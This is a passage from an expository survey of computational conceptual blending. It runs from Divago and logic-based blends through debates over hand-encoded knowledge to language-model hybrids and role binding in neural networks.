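Suppose one monk starts at the bottom and climbs at 1 km per hour, while the other starts 6 km up the path and descends at 2 km per hour. They meet after t = (0 − 6)/(−2 − 1) = 2 hours. Nobody entered that number or wrote a rule about monks. As printed, the rule does not check that t is positive, so if the monks walked away from each other at the same speeds, it would give t = −2, a meeting two hours before they set out.

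### Letting a goal guide the blend

Divago repeats its rules until the blend stops changing, but Pereira warns that some sets of rules loop forever. Li and colleagues argue more generally that a program with many rules and frames could keep adding details long after they had stopped being useful. They propose that the goal, which they already use to choose what enters the blend, should also determine when to stop.

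They demonstrate this with a program that invents gadgets for stories. In one case, a character called Alice has the flu, and the story requires her to get rid of it by giving it to Bob. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from two goals, that Bob has the virus and that Alice does not, and gathers related knowledge about viruses, coughing and curing.
2. It searches a short list of known objects for one that achieves something analogous. It finds a toy phone, which carries a voice from one person to another.
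3. It works backwards from the goals, adding actions that achieve them. The phone can infect Bob by transmitting the virus, but the virus must first get into the phone. Coughing into the phone, by analogy with speaking into it, puts it there.
4. Each new action may have requirements, which become further goals. The program stops when it has met every goal or treated it as a basic property of the gadget.

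The result is a phone that transmits flu, a gadget that also appears in the Japanese comic *Doraemon*. The phone's ability to transmit flu does not follow from the program's stored knowledge, in which a toy phone can transmit only a voice. The program ignores that restriction to reach its goal. Li and colleagues allow this because imaginary gadgets are supposed to do impossible things.

The program also adds ordinary details, such as people putting down the phone after a call. These actions serve no goal but return the story world to normal. Somebody labelled the hanging-up action by hand in the description of the toy phone, so the program does not work it out itself.

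Goals can also help choose the inputs. A second program by Li and colleagues looks for a real object that can stand in for a lightsaber, the glowing sword from Star Wars, in pretend play. It rejects a log as too hard to handle and picks the remaining object whose attributes are closest to the lightsaber's, such as a cardboard tube. It then transfers the lightsaber's most distinctive attributes to that object, so a player might swing the tube while making a buzzing noise.

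Working from goals should reduce the search considerably, because the program checks only actions that contribute to a goal. Li and colleagues argue this but report no timings, and they note that in the worst case the program still has to check every possibility. The approach also needs a goal precise enough to write in logic, such as "give Bob the flu", which rules out goals like "think of an interesting home".

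### Image schemas as shared structure

Without a precise goal, a program needs another way to decide which similarities matter. One of Divago's mappings for the house and the boat pairs the roof with the vessel and the body of the house with the sail. Pairing the body with the vessel would be better, since the concept maps describe both as containers.

Hedblom, Kutz and Neuhaus (2016), in *Image schemas in computational conceptual blending*, propose looking first for image schemas, which are basic patterns that people learn from bodily experience, starting in infancy. A child learns about support from often seeing plates on tables, and about containment from being in cribs and houses. Hedblom and her co-authors want to build a library of these patterns in logic, so that a program can use them as generic spaces.

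In a simplified definition, a container is a material object that has a cavity as a part and contains whatever is in that cavity. An example is "mother ship", which blends a mother with a spaceship. The womb and the cargo space both correspond to the docking space, and the smaller ships inside correspond to children. The smaller ships can also leave, much as a child is born, but the logic used for the example cannot adequately represent such events.

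Containment pairs the interior of the house with the interior of the boat, and the resident with the passenger. It would therefore favour the mapping that pairs the body of the house with the vessel. If a fuller definition of containment included moving in and out, a program could infer that residents can board and leave a houseboat, even if that information is in neither input.

The method also depends less on wording than matching names does. A program tries to find a schema f and a renaming σ of its terms such that the input O logically implies the renamed schema:

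O ⊨ σ(f)

The input must state or imply containment. Eppe and colleagues' house specification includes the fact that a resident lives in the house, but it has no concept of an interior, so containment does not follow from it. Somebody would have to add that living in a house involves being inside it.

Two inputs may also contain different versions of a schema. A mother ship travels from a starting point to a destination, whereas a moon follows an orbit that has neither. Hedblom and colleagues therefore arrange schemas in families and use the most specific pattern that covers both versions, which here is movement along a path. The blend can then use either kind of movement, giving a space station that orbits a planet or a moon that travels like a ship.

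The idea that image schemas lead to better blends was still a hypothesis in 2016. Hedblom and colleagues planned to have human judges compare blends made with image schemas to other blends, but had not yet done so.

### The case of "face-palm"

The structure that two concepts share can also be misleading. *Deciphering The Cookie Monster* (Hedblom, Righetti and Kutz, 2021) discusses the word "face-palm", slang for an emotional reaction that people express by covering their eyes with a hand. In an ontology, a face and a palm have in common that they are body parts, but a face-palm isn't one.

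Under the simpler definition of amalgams, a blend must keep everything in the generic space. Because "face" and "palm" are both body parts, every amalgam of them is also a body part, so no search or scoring method can find the right meaning.

Hedblom and colleagues suggest looking at affordances, the actions an object makes possible for a body. These often come in matching pairs. A cup can hold liquid and coffee needs something to hold it, so a coffee cup makes sense even though cups and coffee have little in common. Their detailed example is the Cookie Monster, a puppet from *Sesame Street*. Their ontology contains no direct relation between monsters and cookies, so they generalise "monster" to "living being" and "cookie" to "food". Living beings eat food, so making both terms specific again gives a monster that eats cookies.

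Hedblom and colleagues then transfer the most prominent properties of each input. Monsters are abnormal, so the Cookie Monster eats abnormally. The sweetness of cookies becomes a sweet character, which conflicts with the scariness of monsters. They give priority to sweetness because they already know that the Cookie Monster is charming. They call identifying the right properties one of the biggest challenges for future work.

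They do not apply the method to "face-palm" itself. A program might derive the gesture from the facts that hands can cover things and faces can be covered. But hands can also wash, stroke or slap a face. Even if the program picked the right action, affordances would not explain why people cover their faces in exasperation or embarrassment. The program would also need knowledge about how people express emotions.

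### New or already latent?

On one reading, the emergent structure in these systems was already implicit in what people had stored. A researcher worked out that a one-legged creature would have to jump, Pereira wrote this as a rule, and Divago applied it. The water tank rule leaves even less for the program to find, since it already includes the house, the water and the tank. Even the flu phone breaks a stored restriction only because the program's designers chose to allow this.

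The other reading emphasises that something has to bring a rule's conditions together. Nothing in the descriptions of horses and birds implies that a horse with wings exists. Blending supposes one, and the rules then determine what else would be true of it. In a related argument, Pereira calls the process invention because the program does not reach a result by logically sound steps, even if that result could be deduced from the knowledge base. A general rule can also have consequences that its author never considered, as when the rule about motion gives a meeting time for two monks.

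The second reading is more convincing when the rules are more general. The rule about motion applies to any two travellers on a line, while the rule about the tank covers little more than the case that inspired it. But even general rules only produce new facts about particular blends. For example, Divago can infer that any number of odd-legged creatures jump, but it could not have derived the reason a one-legged creature needs to jump.

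## What a well-formed knowledge base contributes

An accurate knowledge base can still be of little use for blending. The same fact can be written as "passengers ride boats" or "boats carry passengers", but the system of Eppe and colleagues can match only the first wording with "a resident lives in a house". A knowledge base is well-formed for a blending procedure to the extent that its facts suit that procedure.

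### Seven conditions

The worked examples went wrong for different reasons, so it helps to divide well-formedness into separate conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Both inputs use the same terms for the same relations, or the program can translate between them | Corresponding facts remain unmatched, and the blend is close to a plain union |
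| Matching level of detail | Both inputs describe things at a similar grain | Little corresponds, or only trivial things do, such as a horse's four hooves and a bird's two wings |
| Compatible types | Elements that ought to correspond can fill the same roles | The rules block a sensible pairing, such as the boat with the resident |
| Explicit conflicts | The knowledge base states which facts exclude each other | The blend keeps both facts, as in a home on land and water |
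| Sensible weights | Priorities and degrees of belief reflect what matters in the combination | A worse candidate wins, and the pet fish stays grey |
| Relevance | The facts bear on the purpose of the blend | Leftovers survive in the blend or determine the mapping |
| Coverage | The facts needed for new structure are present | The blend is consistent but thin, like a houseboat that cannot drift |

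If any of the first three conditions fails, the blend can be little more than a union of its inputs. To find the cause, one has to change the inputs one feature at a time, for instance by renaming a relation and then reversing the order of its arguments.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, give a small example of the vocabulary condition. Their program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), normally matches two relations only if they have the same name. It therefore finds nothing in common between these two facts:

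louder(Fred, Gina)
bigger(Bruno, Peewee)

But the same facts can also take this form:

greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina))
greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee))

Somebody has divided the same facts into parts differently, so the relation is now the same in both, and SME pairs loudness with size. The analogy can then go further. Giving Gina a megaphone corresponds to giving Peewee stilts, since each evens out a difference.

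Whether the first version is ill-formed depends on the program. An extension of SME can match two different relations if they have a close common ancestor in a hierarchy of concepts, so it might match "louder" and "bigger" as they stand.

The seven conditions do not require statements to be true. A false statement can use the right vocabulary, have the right level of detail, and lead to a good blend. False statements would be a serious defect in factual reasoning, but they are often acceptable in fiction and advertising.

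Relevance and coverage also conflict. The number of rooms in a house matters for a floating hotel but not for a houseboat. A knowledge base that covers both blends contains facts that each one doesn't need, so a person or program has to select the relevant facts each time. Critics of hand-made inputs argue that this selection requires most of the intelligence.

### The argument that the encoder does the creative work

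Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this criticism in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. Their main targets were SME and BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from tables of data. Applied to blending, the argument runs as follows:

1. What a program produces depends heavily on how somebody has described the inputs.
2. In the published successes, people who had the result in mind chose the descriptions.
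3. Choosing a description is the hard part of the task, and the creative part.
4. No separate module could do that part in advance, because the right description depends on what one is comparing.
5. The person who encodes the inputs therefore does most of the creative work, and the program only completes it.

Chalmers and colleagues wrote about perception, broadly understood as making sense of a situation, so the references to creativity extend their argument.

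Their evidence for the first two steps is that designing an input for SME involves many somewhat arbitrary choices, that the program is highly sensitive to each of them, and that the published inputs were just right for the intended analogies. BACON similarly received the relevant quantities in a neat form, whereas Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them.

For the fourth step, they use the example of DNA. Someone who compares DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that come apart, while someone who compares it to a program's source code thinks of information that a cell translates into proteins. A person may have one rich description of DNA in long-term memory, but each comparison brings out a different part of it.

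Their alternative is Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does aabbcc change to?" Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their order. It describes the strings while it looks for correspondences between them, so its description of one string depends on the others. For example, it may group aabbcc into aa, bb and cc, then change the last group to get aabbdd.

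### The reply of Forbus and colleagues

Forbus and colleagues agree that the results of a comparison depend crucially on the representations, but they dispute that people always tailor the inputs to the result. The inputs to the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, so the program has to select the best interpretation from a larger set. In several systems, other programs compute many of the inputs.

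Their main example is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learns physical theories by analogy. In one test, it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put into cold water. It proceeded roughly like this:

1. It tried to explain the changes with its existing theories and failed, because it had no theory of heat.
2. It searched its explained examples for similar behaviour and found one in which a flow of liquid equalises two pressures.
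3. SME matched the two behaviours, pairing temperature with pressure, and carried over the explanation. This created a new process, in effect a flow of heat.
4. The new process had gaps, since it was unclear what corresponded to the liquid or to the path it flows along. PHINEAS used background knowledge and further analogies to fill them. For example, it had stored facts that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid.
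5. It simulated the new theory to check whether it explained the original observations.

PHINEAS therefore alternates between matching descriptions and extending them. Forbus and colleagues use this to answer the claim that no separate module could prepare the descriptions. Two processes can depend on each other and still be separable, just as physiologists can study breathing and circulation as separate systems. They discuss an experiment in which people compared a drawing of an ambiguous creature with one of two others. People said the ambiguous creature had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged creature, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one. A program could reproduce this by first describing the shapes only as bumps, then comparing the drawings, and using the comparison to decide which bumps count as prongs.

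The reply also applies the criticism to Copycat. Copycat can match "successor" with "predecessor" only because its designers listed which concepts may stand in for each other and set a number for how easily each substitution happens. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, likewise mentions the possible criticism that a designer codes Copycat's small rules in advance. Forbus and colleagues add that Copycat had 26 relational predicates and PHINEAS 174. In a typical problem, Copycat worked with 15 relations between entities and PHINEAS with 88.

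These counts make it hard to argue that SME works only with tiny inputs, but they do not measure how much of the work people did. People also wrote PHINEAS's theories and its explained examples. PHINEAS's general simulator of physical processes is better evidence, because researchers had developed it independently and used it in other projects, so they had not designed it around the brick.

### How far the argument applies to blending

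Blends depend on how their inputs are described. Reversing the arguments of one relation cut the houseboat's lead over the plain union from three points to one, and raising a single degree of belief made the pet fish grey.

The charge of tailoring is fair for some examples. The printed descriptions of the house and the boat correspond element by element, and Eppe and colleagues had to rewrite numbers as lists before their program could find its lemma. Schorlemmer and Plaza similarly complain that earlier blending systems for interfaces, stories, poems and visual patterns depend strongly on hand-crafted knowledge of one domain. But the charge doesn't fit Pereira's experiment with Divago, which used noun descriptions that another researcher had written for a different program. The results were less impressive, which suggests that tailoring had helped elsewhere, although a different procedure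 might have done better with the same nouns.

To test whether inputs have been tailored to the program, one could ask people to describe a hundred concepts without knowing which ones the program will combine. Judges would then rate the resulting blends. Comparing these ratings with ratings of blends made from specially prepared inputs would give an estimate of how much the person encoding the knowledge contributes.

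The third step, that choosing the description is the creative part, is probably the weakest, at least when one description serves many blends. An encoder who writes twenty attributes for each of two cars has not considered the million or so combinations they allow. Nobody had written the list lemma into the theory of lists either. The encoder sets the range of possible results, but a program may still find something in that range that the encoder overlooked. The argument is much stronger when someone has cut the inputs down to fit a single blend, because that leaves the program almost nothing to find.

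The claim about separate modules is too strong for blending as well. The same printed description of a boat is used for both the houseboat and the boathouse, although the two blends use different parts of it. A fixed description can therefore support more than one blend if the program can select from it. The system of Eppe and colleagues can rename and delete elements, but if the generic space is almost empty, it cannot go back and describe the house in other terms, whereas PHINEAS can extend its account of heat.

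### AM and Eurisko

The person who encodes a program's knowledge can also help it without having a particular result in mind. The best-known case is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics. AM began with roughly a hundred concepts, such as sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing new concepts and judging which were interesting. It arrived at numbers, multiplication, primes, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

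AM stored definitions as short functions in the programming language Lisp, and it produced many new concepts by making small changes to these functions. One function tests whether two lists are equal. Leaving aside the case where a list runs out, it works like this:

equal(x, y) = equal(first(x), first(y)) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))

If AM deletes the part that compares first elements, the function only steps through the rest of each list. It then returns true for any two lists of the same length, whatever they contain. This is very close to the idea of a number, which is what three apples and three boats have in common.

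*Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics. Many ideas in elementary mathematics can be written as short Lisp functions, so a small change to one useful idea has a good chance of producing another. Lenat had not written prime numbers into AM, but he had chosen a language that made interesting mathematics easy to find.

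Lisp was much less suitable for heuristics. Lenat wanted the successor program, Eurisko, to invent heuristics too, but each one was a long piece of Lisp code, and small changes almost always made it useless. A new language fixed this by dividing a heuristic into many small, meaningful parts, so that changing one part again produced something sensible. Eurisko went on to design a fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981. Lenat had regularly inspected and guided its work, and he credited the win roughly 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

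AM mostly modified single concepts instead of blending two, but the explanation also applies to blending. The blend of numbers and lists worked well partly because both theories define their functions by the same kind of recursion, so changing the names in a statement about one produces a meaningful statement about the other. Everyday concepts such as houses and boats have no such common form, so whoever describes them has to create one, and may have to create another for the next pair of concepts.

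### ConceptNet and mined frames

Taking inputs from a knowledge base built for other purposes can reduce tailoring. ConceptNet is a large semantic network of everyday facts, many of them contributed by volunteers. In *Going Into Greater Depth in the Quest for Hidden Frames*, Gonçalves, Bembenek and colleagues used a custom version with 1,229,508 concepts and 1,791,604 relations. They wanted to find frames automatically because Pereira had to write Divago's frames by hand.

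They treat a frame as a pattern of relations that recurs with different concepts. For example, the pattern

ability(A, C), purpose(B, C), partOf(B, A)

fits a bird (A), its wing (B) and flying (C). It also fits anything else that has a part for doing what it can do. This is close to Divago's "new ability" frame.

An evolutionary algorithm changes patterns by adding or removing relations, and keeps the patterns that do best on three measures: how often the pattern occurs in ConceptNet, how many different relations it contains, and how many closed loops it has.

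Gonçalves and colleagues included loops because they think a closed pattern feels more complete, which they admit is a subjective reason. Five runs averaging 48 hours each produced 90,964 patterns.

Some of the patterns make sense as frames, such as one in which a mathematician influences another with the same interest, as George Boole influenced Claude Shannon. Another is a curiosity that links a pregnant cat with a kitten that can fall asleep in your arms and does not want to be thrown into a lake. Both patterns occur at least 1,000 times in ConceptNet, so frequency alone does not identify useful frames. Gonçalves and colleagues built a graphical tool to help people sort through the results. They note that ConceptNet contains wrong, biased and funny facts, though they think these might be useful for creative work.

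Four relations were removed before the search because they were considered too generic: "is a", "derived from", "synonym" and "similar to". This may be sensible for finding frames, but a program that generalises "land" to "medium" needs the "is a" links. Cleaning can therefore make a knowledge base better for one procedure and worse for another.

Coverage is also thin. These totals imply an average of at most about three relations per concept, fewer than a houseboat blend needs from either input. Gonçalves and colleagues left the effect of the mined frames on blends to future work, so their experiment shows that mining can produce frames in bulk, but not that the frames improve blends.

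### Graphs extracted from text

Programs can also build descriptions from ordinary text. Diarmuid O'Donoghue and colleagues did this in the Dr Inventor project to look for analogies between research papers. A parser turns sentences into triples of a subject, a verb and an object, which form a graph where triples that mention the same thing share a node.

This saves an expert from writing the triples, but the graph inherits the wording of the text. From "Residents occupy the house" and "The boat carries passengers", a simple extractor would get

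occupy(resident, house)
carry(boat, passenger)

The person comes first in one triple and second in the other, the same mismatch that weakened the houseboat blend. Text also tends to omit facts that readers take for granted, such as that a house stands on land. Extraction therefore adds knowledge, but a later step still has to make the vocabulary consistent and fill in the missing facts.

### Three claims about knowledge

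The dispute about inputs involves three different claims:

- A blending system needs knowledge.
- It needs explicit knowledge, in statements that a program can search and reason over.
- It needs knowledge that somebody has prepared for the task.

Hardly anyone disputes that blending requires knowledge, since the idea that a pet fish lives in a bowl comes from neither "pet" nor "fish" alone. The other two claims, that this knowledge must be explicit and that it must be prepared for the task, are independent of each other. ConceptNet's knowledge is explicit but was not prepared for blending. A language model learns a great deal from text but doesn't store it as explicit statements. Prompting the model for particular properties prepares its knowledge for a task, even without a knowledge base. Experiments that combine language models with graphs and schemas can therefore test the two claims separately.

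### PopBlends

An early experiment of this kind used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is now of historical interest. Wang, Petridis and colleagues (2023), in *PopBlends*, built a system that helps amateur designers combine a product with a film or television series. It first looks for a connecting concept, such as "racing" for *Star Wars* and swimming, and then for scenes and pictures that fit it. They compared three ways to find the connection:

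- Without GPT-3, the system takes plot summaries from Wikipedia, finds the sentences closest in meaning to the product, and picks out the most relevant word.
- In the mixed version, it extracts characters, organisations, places and objects from the summaries. It then asks GPT-3 for activities, adjectives and catchphrases that go with each, which gives 600 attributes per film or series.
- In the full version, it asks GPT-3 directly which character, organisation, place, object or action goes with the product, and why.

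Annotators judged the results for 30 pairs, each made up of a product and a film or series. The proportion of connecting concepts related to both items was 56.0% without GPT-3, 55.3% in the mixed version and 58.7% in the full version. The standard was lenient: a relation counted if either of two annotators accepted it.

The similar scores suggest that explicit source text wasn't needed to find some connection, and that using it didn't hurt. But the comparison doesn't fully separate explicit from learned knowledge, because even the version without GPT-3 used a trained model to measure similarity in meaning.

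The two methods differed more in their errors than in their scores. Matching plot sentences sometimes confused two senses of a word, for example linking Han Solo with a solo swimmer. GPT-3 generated false facts, including an underground fighting ring in Jabba the Hutt's palace as a link to boxing. Wang and colleagues point out that a designer could still use that idea by putting two boxers in the palace.

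With PopBlends, people found twice as many blends as by brainstorming and searching the internet, with half the mental demand. People still did much of the work. Wang and colleagues chose the categories and the questions, and used professional advertisements to derive two recipes for combining pictures. Users ticked related words to specify the product's meaning and chose the pictures to combine. GPT-3 mainly improved coverage, while people still handled relevance and the level of detail.

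### Language models that fill a fixed schema

Later hybrids give the language model a more detailed template to fill in. Lippolis, Nuzzolese and Gangemi (2025), in *Enhancing multimodal analogical reasoning with Logic Augmented Generation*, use such a hybrid to detect and interpret metaphors, though not to invent them. For the sentence "Crime has infected communities everywhere", a parser first builds a graph with crime as the cause of the infection. A language model then extends the graph according to an ontology of blending, which has slots for the two inputs, the structure they share, and the blend. The model must also identify which roles correspond.

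Lippolis and colleagues removed the graph and the blending instructions in turn. The table shows the percent accuracy for deciding whether a sentence is metaphorical (first three columns) and for finding the property that links two things in a picture (last column).

| Version | MOH-X (300 sentences) | TroFi (300 sentences) | Their own set (147 sentences) | Pictures (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.3 | 84.6 | 80.1 | 67.0 |
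| Without blending instructions | 81.6 | 81.9 | 78.6 | 68.6 |
| Without the graph | 78.6 | 83.9 | 70.0 | 56.2 |

The graph made a clear difference in three of the four tests. On TroFi, the gain was only about two sentences. The blending instructions helped on MOH-X, but they made a difference of only about two sentences on the new set, and results on the pictures were slightly better without them. This is moderate evidence that explicit knowledge helps and weaker evidence that a blending schema does. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date, and a stronger model might gain less from the graph.

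Detecting a metaphor is also much easier than filling in the schema correctly. The system identified both the source and the target in only 25.6% of cases on one set and 34.3% on another. On the second set, it identified both for 51.6% of general metaphors but 8% of scientific ones. Answers that were too specific or too general made up about a third of the errors on the first set and over two fifths on the second. A fixed schema ensures that the model names a source, but not that it chooses the right level of detail, such as "disease" rather than "infection" or "harm". The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately well, so some of these errors may reflect differences in judgment.

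Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use a schema to create new images. Their system takes a picture that contains a visual metaphor and transfers the idea to another subject. The schema has seven parts:

- the subject;
- the carrier, which is the thing or setting that the picture merges with the subject;
- the subject's usual attributes;
- the mood and composition of the picture;
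- the generic space, meaning the relation that subject and carrier share;
- the violations, where the subject breaks the norms of the carrier;
- the emergent meaning.

A model that handles both text and images fills in the schema for the original picture. It then keeps the generic space, finds a new carrier for the new subject, and works out new violations and a new meaning. In one example, the shared relation is that a food resembles a landmark of the region it comes from. For American fries, the system chose New York buildings shaped like fries, while other image generators only swapped the food.

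After generating an image, the system checks it and can revise the prompt, the carrier or even the generic space. Forbus and colleagues defended this kind of return to the description, which the houseboat program lacks. The system rarely went all the way back to the original picture, which it analysed only 1.14 times on average.

People rated the ingenuity of the metaphors on a five-point scale:

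| Version | Ingenuity |
|---|---|
| Simple request to transfer the idea | 2.75 |
| Schema described in a single prompt | 3.69 |
| Several stages without the schema | 3.66 |
| Several stages with the schema, but no step for adapting it to the new subject | 3.71 |
| Several stages with the schema, but no checking | 4.05 |
| Full system | 4.56 |

The schema and the stages each improved the results by nearly a point on their own, and using both improved them more. This supports the claim that preparation helps, even with a recent model that already has ample knowledge. It does not show that preparation is necessary, because the single prompt and the unstructured stages also worked fairly well.

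Language models also rated the full system above the single prompt, but the size of the effect is less certain. For how well the carrier suits the subject, the gain was 0.84 points out of ten when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, 0.66 with Claude and 0.47 with GPT-5.2. The largest gain came from the judge most likely to favour the system's output, because Gemini 3 Pro also did the reasoning inside the system. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the judges as distinct from the model used for checking.

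The model now supplies the facts, chooses the carrier and proposes the meaning, all of which a person had to encode for the houseboat. People still decide which seven parts a metaphor has, the order in which the model fills them in, which parts must stay the same, and what counts as a failure. They also supply the original picture, a metaphor someone else made that already contains the central relation of each new image, such as the likeness between a food and a landmark.

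## Combining concepts in vectors, neural networks and image generators

A neural network represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the data. It does not store statements such as "a boat is on water", so nobody has to set priorities for a house and a boat or give their relations matching names. Learned systems might avoid depending on carefully written inputs if they can combine vectors without losing the structure that distinguishes a houseboat from a boathouse.

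### Adding and averaging vectors

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. Suppose a system uses two numbers for each word:

dog = (2, 1),  bites = (0, 3),  man = (1, 4)

"Dog bites man" then becomes (2 + 0 + 1, 1 + 3 + 4) = (3, 8). "Man bites dog" contains the same three vectors, so it also becomes (3, 8). Multiplying the numbers position by position has the same flaw, since both sentences give (0, 12).

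A third method is interpolation, which takes a weighted average of two vectors a and b:

α · a + (1 − α) · b, with α between 0 and 1

If "house" is the vector (4, 1) and "boat" is (2, 5), their midpoint is (3, 3) for both "houseboat" and "boathouse". Raising the weight of "house" to 0.75 moves the result to (3.5, 2), which makes the combination more like a house but cannot represent the fact that people live in a houseboat while a boathouse stores boats.

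### Binding fillers to roles

Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as a solution in the late 1980s. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains it in terms of fillers, such as "dog", and roles, such as "subject", each with its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers. One then adds the grids for all the pairs.

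Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out.

| Sentence | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | 2, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Man bites dog | 1, 2 | 4, 1 |

The two sentences now differ. To find who does the biting in the first one, we multiply each row by the subject role and add the products: 2 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 2 and 1 · 1 + 4 · 0 = 1. The result is (2, 1), the vector for "dog". This recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

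A system could also distinguish the sentences by learning one vector for "dog as subject" and an unrelated one for "dog as object". But it would need a separate vector for every word in every position, and it couldn't apply what it learned about dogs as subjects to dogs as objects.

Role binding can also distinguish the two blends of house and boat. In a houseboat, the boat fills the role of home and a person is the occupant, while in a boathouse, the house is the home and the boat is the occupant. These roles correspond to the two arguments of liveIn(resident, house) in the logical versions. They do not determine which properties the blend keeps, so to form a houseboat, a system still needs a way to keep the boat's location on water and drop the house's location on land.

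### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot explain why human thought has this kind of structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This dependence is called systematicity.
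2. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c). It has to represent the relation and the three people separately, so by default it can also represent I(b, c, a).
3. A neural network can represent the first sentence without representing Ann, Bill and Claire as separate parts. Nothing in its design guarantees that it can represent the second.
4. If a network does guarantee this, it does so by implementing a symbolic system, and the symbols provide the explanation.

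The argument is compatible with networks behaving systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list and handle every one correctly. But the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than, say, three.

Smolensky accepted that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically and that networks do not, and he offered tensor products as a way for networks to have it too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts another reply, by Kenneth Aizawa, that symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can write a symbolic system that allows "a" only in first place, but they object that this takes extra rules that need justifying. But such rules are common in blending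 programs. For example, the ontology that lets only persons live in objects can represent a person living in a boat but not a boat living in a house.

### Training networks to combine

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni addressed this challenge by training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of puzzles in small artificial languages. In one language, "fep" might stand for a disc of a particular colour and "blicket" for repeating the previous disc three times. For each puzzle, the network was given some examples and had to work out the meaning of a new phrase. In the main test, one colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, and the network had to combine it with words like "blicket". Lake and Baroni reported that the trained network combined words as systematically as people do.

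Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training and made unsystematic errors even on familiar kinds of problem. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) describes several other cases in which the network failed to compose reliably. Human participants did the task without such training. Lake and Baroni prepared the exercises by designing a family of languages, each with four colour words and three rules, instead of writing descriptions of particular concepts.

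*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new arrangements of parts learned in other arrangements. In the test, small transformers translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, a phrase like "the cake on the plate" appears only as an object. The test sentences use such phrases as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

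Moisio and colleagues added a different kind of phrase to the training sentences, such as "a man painting the spaceship", and varied where it appeared.

| Added phrases | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| In subjects only | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% |

The added phrases helped only when they appeared in both positions. The proposed explanation is that the network needs evidence that noun phrases of different shapes are interchangeable, which it gets when several shapes appear in the same positions. The gain varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. Adding examples with new words in the same structures did not help. In a version with a slightly different output format, enlarging the training set by 60% this way changed accuracy from 2.1% to 1.7%.

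Some researchers consider this test unfair, because nothing in the original training data shows that such phrases can be subjects. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand long subjects with a structure they have never met. They also cite work in which pretrained language models processed the same sentences without difficulty, since ordinary text contains the structure. The failures therefore apply to small networks with narrow training data and provide little evidence about how current language models handle grammar.

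Rearranging phrases is also easier than combining concepts in one respect, because the phrases do not change each other. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) argues that common tests leave out interactions, in which the effects of one step cancel or hide those of another. It reports a performance gap on such problems even when the answers were no longer than those in training. Combining concepts often involves such interactions, as when peeling an apple removes its redness.

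### Role binding inside trained networks

McCoy and colleagues examined whether trained networks bind words to roles without being designed to. They fitted a tensor product formula to a network's internal vectors, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output. If the network still gave the right answer, the formula had captured the information needed to produce it.

They ran the fullest version of this test on GPT-OSS, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, the replacement changed average accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. They could also move a word from one role in a sentence to another by editing the vectors. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", for example, they subtracted "polite" as a description of the object and added it as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually responded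 as if the economists had been polite. Over 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

The formula also worked for many pairs of words and roles that McCoy and colleagues had left out when fitting it, which would be impossible if the network used an unrelated vector for each pair. This result is strong evidence that these networks have something like constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that the design of such networks does not guarantee this. McCoy and colleagues hold that networks approximate symbol systems without implementing them exactly. How training produces this structure is still an open question, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation has not been met.

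McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs only from their formula, and the networks had already learned from their full training data, so the experiment did not test whether a network can handle combinations missing from its own training. They suggest that a network might develop well-structured vectors only for combinations it was trained on. In word vectors learned from text, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen", although later researchers have questioned how well such sums work. If "queen" had been missing from the text, training would never have moved its vector to the right place.

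The best formula for GPT-OSS also relied on roles, such as "adjective modifying the direct object", that the researchers had defined separately for each task.

### Blending learned models of game levels

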